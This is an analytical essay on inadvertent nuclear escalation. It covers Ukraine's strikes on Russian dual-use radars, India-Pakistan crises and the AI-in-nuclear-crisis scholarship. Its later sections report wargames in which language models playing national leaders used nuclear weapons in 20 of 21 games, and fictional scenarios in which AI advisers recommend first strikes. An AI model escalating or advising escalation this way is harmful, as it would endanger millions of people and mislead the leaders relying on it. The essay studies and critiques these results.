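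On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons, launching more than 100 small drones from trucks near several air bases, one of them in Siberia. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed. Russia had been using the same types of bomber to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine had a clear conventional motive for the attack.

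Russian and Ukrainian negotiators still met in Istanbul the day after Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers. Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that he would have to respond to the raid, and Russia launched large missile and drone attacks on Ukraine. The war escalated for a time, but only by conventional means. Losing the bombers also did little to weaken Russia's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because missiles on land and at sea carry most of its long-range warheads.

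In November 2026 Ukraine struck another radar, in Russia's Smolensk region. Ukrainian military intelligence said the station monitored airspace and outer space and supported Russian air and missile defences, according to Militarnyi's *Defense Intelligence of Ukraine Confirms Strike on Russian Aerospace Surveillance Facility* (2026). Satellite images compared in Militarnyi's *Russians Turned MRIK-VKO Radar Station Toward Ukraine Before DIU Strike* (2026) show that Russian troops turned the antenna about 45 degrees between September 2024 and October 2026, from Poland and other NATO countries towards Ukraine.

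At 300 kilometres, the radar could detect only targets flying above 10.5 kilometres, so it was useless against low-flying drones. But it covered the likely path of ballistic missiles fired from Ukraine at Moscow, and it could pass targets to the capital's missile defences. Because the radar had a role in the war, Russia had good reason to understand why Ukraine wanted to destroy it. Russia was therefore less likely to misread this attack than the one at Orsk, which had no obvious conventional purpose. Militarnyi mentions no Russian response.

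### Kargil and the fighting of May 2025

Hersman's third route begins with her objection that the secure second strike is a "big-state" phenomenon. A large country can spread out its weapons and hope that its government survives an attack. Israel and North Korea may lack the territory to do this, so in a crisis their leaders may feel that "the first move is also the only move".

This claim is too strong as a general rule. Retaliation requires only surviving weapons and someone with the authority to fire them, and even a small country can keep missiles on submarines. But a small state that ensures that someone can fire by giving launch authority to junior commanders runs the risk Krepinevich saw in delegation.

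Hersman also suspects that smaller nuclear powers take larger risks because they expect a great power to rescue them. Her example is the Kargil conflict of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani forces seized positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control. At the height of the fighting, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, insisted on meeting President Clinton, and the United States helped arrange a way out. Strobe Talbott, then US deputy secretary of state, later wrote that the world had been closer to nuclear war than in the Cuban missile crisis.

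Sharif's request shows that he wanted American help once the fighting was under way, but not that Pakistan started the operation because it expected a rescue. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* points out that the plan for Kargil was old and that Pakistan's political aims predated its nuclear weapons. One of those aims, however, was to get other countries involved in the Kashmir dispute, which is close to what Hersman describes. The conflict did not escalate suddenly. India kept its air force on its own side of the Line of Control, and the fighting stopped after about two months.

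In May 2025 India and Pakistan escalated much further in four days. Gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, in April. On 7 May India struck nine sites it described as militant camps, some of them in Pakistan's Punjab province. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and both sides then used drones on a large scale. On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked Indian bases the same day. Its military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the nuclear arsenal, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting had taken place. A ceasefire followed within hours.

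Each step was larger than the last, much as on Kahn's ladder. The strike on Nur Khan came closest to a wormhole, because Pakistani leaders could have mistaken an attack on an ordinary air base for an attack on their nuclear command. Disinformation was common too. Indian television channels reported an attack on the port of Karachi that never happened, though neither government is known to have acted on such reports.

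The fighting fits Hersman's warning that the peace of 2019 was temporary, since India struck more targets than in 2019 and reached deeper into Pakistan. It doesn't fit well with her new nuclear paradox, in which she suggested that conventional conflict between nuclear powers might become less likely. Her claim about larger powers partly held. On 8 May the American vice-president, JD Vance, called the war "fundamentally none of our business", and two days later Trump announced the ceasefire. India denies that American mediation produced it. In both 1999 and 2025 the United States intervened diplomatically, and neither conflict grew into the "big-state" war that Hersman fears.

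### Talmadge's argument from the Cold War

Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist then at Georgetown University, examined the Cold War record in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019). According to Grauer (2020) in *Article Review 137*, her three cases concern nuclear weapons, precision targeting and the targeting of enemy command systems. She found that such technologies alone rarely gave leaders a reason to escalate. More often they sped up an escalation that had political or military causes.

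NATO's 1954 strategy, MC 48, threatened massive nuclear retaliation when the forces needed to carry out the threat were still rudimentary. Leaders became more cautious as those forces improved. This suggests that better weapons were not driving the threats, because the threats should then have grown as the weapons improved. South Asian Voices finds a similar pattern in 2019, when India bombed Pakistan without the advanced Rafale fighters that its prime minister later wished it had possessed.

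MC 48 was a deliberate threat, though, and Hersman worries mainly about unintended escalation. Talmadge accepts that technology can matter more in such cases, particularly if it convinces leaders that whoever moves first gains an advantage. South Asian Voices adds that this fear may be stronger between India and Pakistan than it was between the superpowers, because they share a border and trust each other so little. Talmadge had earlier argued that a conventional war with the United States could make China fear for its nuclear forces, and that Beijing might then see limited nuclear use as its least bad option.

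The two writers therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Leaders usually choose to start or widen a war for political reasons, but entangled systems can change what their opponent thinks they are doing. Technology may also affect the original choice. *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023) argues that emerging technologies made Russia overconfident in Ukraine. Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, also puts politics first but is more optimistic, concluding that new technology held by the United States and its allies will probably reinforce stability. Russia and China are unlikely to find that reassuring, and crisis stability depends on their fears too.

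### Why the absence of nuclear use proves little

None of these six episodes, three in South Asia and three in Russia, ended in nuclear use, but that doesn't show that the risk was small. If each had carried an independent 10 percent chance of nuclear use, all six would still have ended without it about 53 percent of the time. At 20 percent each, the figure would be 26 percent. Six cases can rule out the idea that such attacks nearly always lead to nuclear war, but they can't distinguish a risk of one in ten from one in a thousand.

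Talmadge (2023), in *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, describes the difficulty of estimating the likelihood of "something that almost never happens". For the same reason, Hersman's supporters cannot assume that every peaceful ending was a lucky escape.

The intermediate steps are more informative. For escalation to happen as Acton describes, one side must attack a dual-use system, the other must misread the motive, and it must then come under pressure to launch. The first step has already happened, at Armavir and Smolensk. Rogozin's suspicions are weak evidence for the second, since he was not speaking for the people who control Russia's nuclear weapons. In 2024 there was no public sign of the third.

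### Can governments reduce the risk?

Hersman doubts that governments can rely on the obvious remedy of separating nuclear systems from conventional ones. Hypersonic weapons and long-range cruise missiles can evade the radars and satellites built to detect ballistic missiles, so the United States may need conventional sensors to warn of a nuclear attack. Conventional forces, in turn, use the nuclear warning network because this is cheaper and more convenient than building a second one. A two-year CSIS study that she led concluded that these mutual dependencies rule out separation as the main way to reduce risk.

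She recommends realistic exercises for senior leaders instead, so that they know before a crisis which systems are dual-use. This would address the most dangerous error in the satellite example, mistaking a dual-use system for a purely nuclear one. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) also suggest starting by raising awareness inside the Chinese, Russian and American governments, partly because each can do this without waiting for the others.

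Countries could also make the loss of any one sensor matter less. According to Grauer, Jacquelyn Schneider argues that crises are more dangerous when countries depend on centralised information systems that an enemy can attack, and safer when they use dispersed networks. Russia's spare radar coverage in 2024 is consistent with this.

Hersman's other proposals are more ambitious. She wants nuclear specialists to work with experts on disinformation, and governments to discuss codes of conduct for information and cyber warfare. She also favours arms-control agreements that let the parties limit different kinds of weapon rather than the same kind. Public satellite images and other open sources could help to verify such agreements if inspectors can tell real evidence from forgeries.

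Most of these measures assume that the nuclear powers control who attacks what. Ukraine chose its own targets and used its own drones against the radars in 2024. Acton acknowledged that a country fighting for its survival might reasonably accept a nuclear risk that Americans would not. Washington told Kyiv at the time that it was concerned, but Ukraine struck the radar in Smolensk two and a half years later.

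## Scenarios, wargames and simulations of AI in a nuclear crisis

When Ukraine hit the Russian radars, officials in Moscow had days to work out what the attacks meant. James Johnson worries about a crisis in which software does much of that interpretation in minutes. No two nuclear powers have yet fought a war in which AI played a large part, so the evidence comes from theory, invented scenarios and games.

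### Posen's three causes, with AI added

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) starts from a 1991 book by the political scientist Barry Posen. Posen asked how a conventional war could turn nuclear without either side intending it, and found three main causes: the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive military doctrine. Johnson argues that AI makes each worse.

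A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive measures make another state less safe. AI can help conventional forces find mobile missile launchers and submarines, which many states rely on for a second strike. Johnson thinks it matters less whether such tracking works than whether the other side believes it does. He writes that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they use outdated or inaccurate budget figures.

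Johnson expects the fog of war to worsen, with leaders receiving more information than they can absorb, trusting less of it and having less time to check it. In 2018 a mistaken phone alert warned people in Hawaii of an incoming ballistic missile. Johnson suggests that North Korea could fake a similar alert during a crisis.

Offensive doctrine leads armed forces to attack an enemy's launchers and command systems early, even in a conventional war. If AI makes such attacks look easier, the enemy has more reason to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them.

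Better tracking has the clearest connection to crisis stability. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and its rival can destroy every one it finds. If the rival finds 90 percent, ten survive, and if it finds 99 percent, only one does. The last few percentage points matter most, but they are the hardest to gain because the defender can move its launchers or add decoys. Johnson acknowledges that AI could help the defender too, for example by making launchers harder to jam or hack.

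### The AI-security dilemma

In *AI and the Bomb*, Johnson describes an "AI-security dilemma". According to *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book in Arms Control Today, this dilemma differs from the older one in three ways. Breakthroughs may come so quickly that states rush to be first. Civilian technology, such as commercial satellites, may have military uses that alarm a rival. And private companies control much of that technology, so a government may fear the actions of foreign firms as well as foreign armies. These are mainly reasons to expect an arms race, though a state that rushes may also bring untested software into a crisis.

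The review quotes Johnson's conclusion that deterrence based on rationality looks "increasingly untenable" in an age of AI and manipulated information. That conclusion sounds more radical than the rest of his work. His 2021 article still treats Kahn's escalation ladder as a useful framework, but adds that AI may create new rungs and shortcuts between them. He also recommends arms control and strategic dialogue, which would make little sense if governments no longer responded to incentives.

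Most of his examples don't require irrational leaders either. In the earlier two-state crisis, a leader with vulnerable forces did better by striking first if the chance of an enemy attack was above 40 percent. A leader who reasoned correctly could still be misled into striking first if a forged video or a faulty warning system made that chance appear to be 80 percent.

His main cases are pairs of states: the United States and China, the United States and Russia, and India and Pakistan. He says more nuclear powers intensify technological competition, but he doesn't analyze how a third rival would change a crisis.

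### Catalytic nuclear war

Catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party sets off a nuclear war between two states, is the part of Johnson's argument that clearly requires more than two actors. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small nuclear power might deliberately start a war between the superpowers. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Johnson argues that the third party no longer needs nuclear weapons and may not even be a state.

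He gives three fictional examples. In one, a group launches a cyberattack that each of two rivals blames on the other. In another, someone floods social media with fake satellite images of a country's nuclear launchers on the move, and its rival strikes first. In the third, hackers working for a government plant a deepfake of foreign commanders planning an attack, and the target's AI intelligence system picks it up.

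The closest real case he mentions is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was false, and the dispute went no further. The case shows that a crude forgery can fool a minister, but also that a denial can easily end the matter when no crisis is under way.

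A forgery could cause a war only if a government believed it, failed to disprove it with its own satellites and radars, and decided it could not wait. Johnson accepts that the rivals might clear up the confusion through private channels. He also thinks less sophisticated groups probably can't attack nuclear command systems yet.

AI could still raise the risk by enabling more groups to try. If each had a hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance of success in a given crisis, ten groups would create a combined risk of about 1 percent, and a hundred a risk of nearly 10 percent. Cheap tools therefore matter even if almost every attempt fails. At a seminar hosted by NTI, Johnson recommended better protection against cyberattacks and authentication codes to make a mistaken launch less likely.

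### The flash war of June 2025

*AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2022) opens with a minute-by-minute account of a fictional war between the United States and China that lasts less than two hours.

In one scenario, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese unmanned vessel and sinks it at 06:30 on 14 June 2025. Bots and deepfakes inflame the dispute, and hackers break into American and Taiwanese military networks. At 07:20 an American AI advisory system, which Washington deployed before it had finished testing, recommends a show of force. The White House sends an autonomous bomber over the Taiwan Strait.

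China's AI adviser detects heavier communications between American headquarters and warns that an attack may be coming. It recommends striking first with conventional weapons against American bases, including Guam, and Chinese leaders agree at 07:50. Five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike. Millions of people die, and afterwards the designers can't fully explain either system's advice.

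AI never controls a nuclear weapon in this story. People approve the bomber flight, the attack on Guam and the nuclear exchange, so a rule that only humans may launch nuclear weapons would not have prevented the war.

A scenario like this can show that a path to war is coherent and where someone might interrupt it, but not how likely it is. The story depends on about six steps:

1. The collision sets off a wave of disinformation and cyberattacks.
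2. The American system treats Chinese movements as a major threat.
3. The White House sends the bomber.
4. The Chinese system expects an American attack.
5. Chinese leaders strike first.
6. American leaders respond with nuclear weapons.

If each step had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would happen about 26 percent of the time after such a collision. At 50 percent each, it would happen less than 2 percent of the time, though the story would read just as well. The last step seems the weakest, because the United States would have many conventional ways to respond to an attack on Guam.

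Johnson has retold the story twice. *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) moves it to 2030 and lists its assumptions, including that both countries have put AI decision systems into their nuclear command networks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025), the war takes up to 48 hours instead of 85 minutes and still ends in a nuclear exchange, so extreme speed can't be essential to the story.

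### Whether small conflicts stay small

The 2024 article uses the flash war to challenge a common reading of Snyder's stability–instability paradox. On that reading, which Johnson calls the red-line model, mutual assured destruction keeps small wars from becoming nuclear. In the rival brinkmanship model, nobody fully controls a small war, so every small war carries some nuclear risk, and states exploit this shared danger to win concessions.

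His second scenario is an invasion of Taiwan in 2030. A swarm of Chinese drones loses contact with its controllers and attacks an American aircraft carrier on its own. An American bomber retaliates against the naval base on Hainan that houses China's missile submarines. Beijing thinks Washington is trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent, attacks American bases in Japan and Guam, and sets off a nuclear device high above the sea near Hawaii as a warning.

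AI starts this escalation when the drones act without orders. However, the decision to bomb a base full of nuclear submarines contributes more to it, and an American president could make that decision after an attack by ordinary aircraft. Johnson cites a 2022 wargame about Taiwan, run by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in which human misunderstanding was enough to cause escalation. CNAS found that each side could cross red lines it did not know the other had drawn, and that China might use a nuclear weapon as a demonstration.

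Johnson says his scenarios illustrate and test the red-line model but do not predict or prove anything. He also lists the method's weaknesses, including hypotheses that can't be falsified and writers who treat new technology as magic. Yet he concludes that the scenarios support the brinkmanship model, which they can't do because he chose how they end. The fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 is better evidence that small conflicts can grow, though it stopped short of nuclear use.

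### Synthetic foresight

Generative AI can produce a detailed simulation of what an enemy might do next, which Johnson (2026) calls "synthetic foresight" in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*. He sees three dangers in it. Leaders who repeatedly see simulations of nuclear war may come to think of it as a normal possibility. Software may produce a confident judgement of hostile intent from an ambiguous move. Each side may also react to its own simulations in ways that confirm what the other side's simulations predicted.

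In one of his scenarios, set in 2028, an American system puts the chance of a Chinese missile attack at 82 percent. American forces go on alert, and a Chinese system then puts the chance of an American attack at 91 percent. China readies its missiles, and the American estimate rises to 95 percent.

This could happen without any new information. Suppose a system initially estimates a 10 percent chance of attack and treats each enemy alert as evidence that triples the odds. Its estimate rises to 25 percent after one alert, 50 percent after two and 75 percent after three. But if the enemy raised its second and third alerts only in response to this side's alerts, those alerts are weak evidence of its original intentions. A system that accounted for this would stop at about 25 percent, below the 40 percent threshold for striking first.

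People make the same mistake without AI, which is why the security dilemma predates computers. To show that AI adds to the danger, Johnson would need evidence that machines make the mistake more often than people do, or that leaders trust a machine's percentage more than an adviser's opinion. He cites research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite contrary evidence. He also cites a 2024 Taiwan crisis simulation, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, in which AI slowed decisions because leaders stopped to examine the reasons for its recommendations.

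### Wargames with human players

The largest relevant experiment with people concerned cyberattacks rather than AI. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a wargame in which 580 players managed a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether a team's own NC3 was vulnerable to a cyberattack and whether the team had a cyber weapon against the enemy's NC3.

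Players who feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Some wanted to delegate or automate launch authority, which could make an accidental launch more likely. Players who had a cyber weapon posed the greater danger, because confidence in it encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

Schneider discusses these results in *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a Texas National Security Review podcast about her 2026 article on cyber operations and nuclear stability. She says she was baffled at first because many scholars expected uncertainty to cause war. In her games, uncertainty made players anxious and slowed them down, while having cyber capabilities made them more certain.

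This counts against Johnson's argument about the fog of war, since the confused players were the cautious ones, but it supports his argument about tracking. Software that leaves a president unsure what is happening may be less dangerous than software that appears to have found nearly all of the enemy's launchers.

The experiment is a limited guide to how real leaders would behave. Players do not risk their families or their countries, and fear might make a real president either more careful or more desperate. The difference between teams with and without a cyber weapon is more reliable than the overall level of violence, because all the teams faced the same artificial conditions.

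Schneider returns to the danger of centralised networks in a 2026 article, using percolation theory, which studies how many connections a network can lose before it stops working. AI can combine data from many sensors, so losing one satellite matters less than it did in the 1960s. But the data still has to be combined somewhere, often in a few data centres, which become attractive targets. She also thinks there is better evidence for deliberate escalation than for inadvertent escalation, which she says scholars love but find hard to prove.

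### Crises played by language models

In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 two-sided games without human players. Three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) reports the result that made headlines, which was that the models used nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. That corresponds to 20 of the 21 games. A single tactical weapon was enough for a game to count, so the figure doesn't mean that 20 games ended in all-out nuclear war.

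In an earlier experiment in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight fictional countries. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, reports that the models tended to escalate, sometimes entered arms races and in a few cases used nuclear weapons. She calls such experiments "limited and stylised".

These results are very weak evidence of how human leaders behave. A language model loses nothing if a simulated city is destroyed, and it may respond as if the exercise were a story in which something dramatic should happen. Johnson points out that the training text probably also biases the models, because scholars have written far more about wars and escalation than about crises that ended quietly. The essay in AI Frontiers adds that there is no data on fighting a nuclear war to train them on.

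The games are more useful as a warning about using models as advisers. A government that asked one of these models for options in a crisis might get a list weighted towards escalation. Payne's games can't show whether this would change the decision, because no human leader was there to reject the advice. To find out, researchers would have to give some human teams advice from a model and others advice from human staff, then compare their decisions.

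### How AI could steady a crisis

Better warning is the most obvious benefit. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, who hosted Schneider on the podcast, recalled a case from Scott Sagan's work on nuclear accidents in which a bear climbing a fence apparently set off an alarm that nearly led to disaster. She imagined software that could give separate probabilities for a saboteur, a missile and a bear.

Suppose a warning system examines 10,000 suspicious events, only one of which is a real attack. A system that wrongly raises the alarm in 1 percent of harmless cases produces about 100 false alarms. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent leaves about ten. Leaders face fewer dangerous moments, but an alarm is still about ten times more likely to be false than real. The improvement could backfire if alarms became so rare that officers stopped questioning them.

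Johnson himself thinks AI warning could be particularly stabilising for countries with weaker sensors than the United States and Russia. It might help China tell whether incoming weapons are nuclear or conventional, and so reduce the danger from entangled systems. He also cites reports that analysts used such tools in a recent crisis between India and Pakistan to clarify activity at Pakistani bases, so that nobody mistook routine movements for nuclear preparations. In the catalytic scenarios, similar tools might expose a forgery or trace a cyberattack to its real source.

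Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks, and they return to the question in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). Zatsepina is more pessimistic and objects that the stabilising uses depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have.

Her objection is right about using AI to verify treaties or to improve communication between enemies. It is less convincing about false alarms, because a government can test its own warning software and keep a second, independent sensor without a rival's permission. Johnson borrows a different objection from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who compared nuclear brinkmanship to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. Better brakes would not make the game safer, because the drivers would go faster. This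 applies to leaders who create danger on purpose, but not to accidents such as a false alarm caused by a bear.

### Russia, China and machines that read signals

Zatsepina is concerned that nuclear powers mean different things by deterrence. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". In the usual Western view, a state deters by threatening to respond. Russian strategists also include active steps to restrain an opponent before it acts. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy aims to keep the opponent uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

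An American AI system trained on American assumptions might misread a Russian warning as preparation for an attack. Zatsepina argues that AI would amplify such misunderstandings, but her analysis is conceptual, and she makes no claims about how Russia's systems work. Software trained on Russian doctrine might interpret such warnings better than the Western analysts who, by her account, wrongly assume that Russians think as they do.

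In 2021 experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre called for AI to analyse the military situation and support decisions on strategic nuclear forces, with officials keeping the final say. Zatsepina also cites a 2025 CNAS report by Jacob Stokes and colleagues on rivalry among the United States, China and Russia as evidence that Russia wants to use AI to shorten decision times, automate data processing and manage escalation.

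The misunderstanding she describes involves only Russia and the West. She adds that China's nuclear expansion and interest in AI make the arms race less predictable, but a three-sided crisis would need a further step. For example, the United States might put its forces on alert against China, and a Russian system might misclassify the alert as aimed at Russia. Russia's response could then alarm both the United States and China.

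None of the experiments tests whether additional rivals make escalation more likely. The wargame with 580 players and Payne's simulations each had two sides. Rivera's simulations had eight, but no two-country version for comparison.

Governments have so far concentrated on who makes the final decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and American law also calls for a human in the loop. The flash war could happen without breaking either rule. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests adding an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. This could cover a collision between a patrol boat and an unmanned vessel, but it would help in Johnson's scenario only if it included Taiwan, whose boat was involved.
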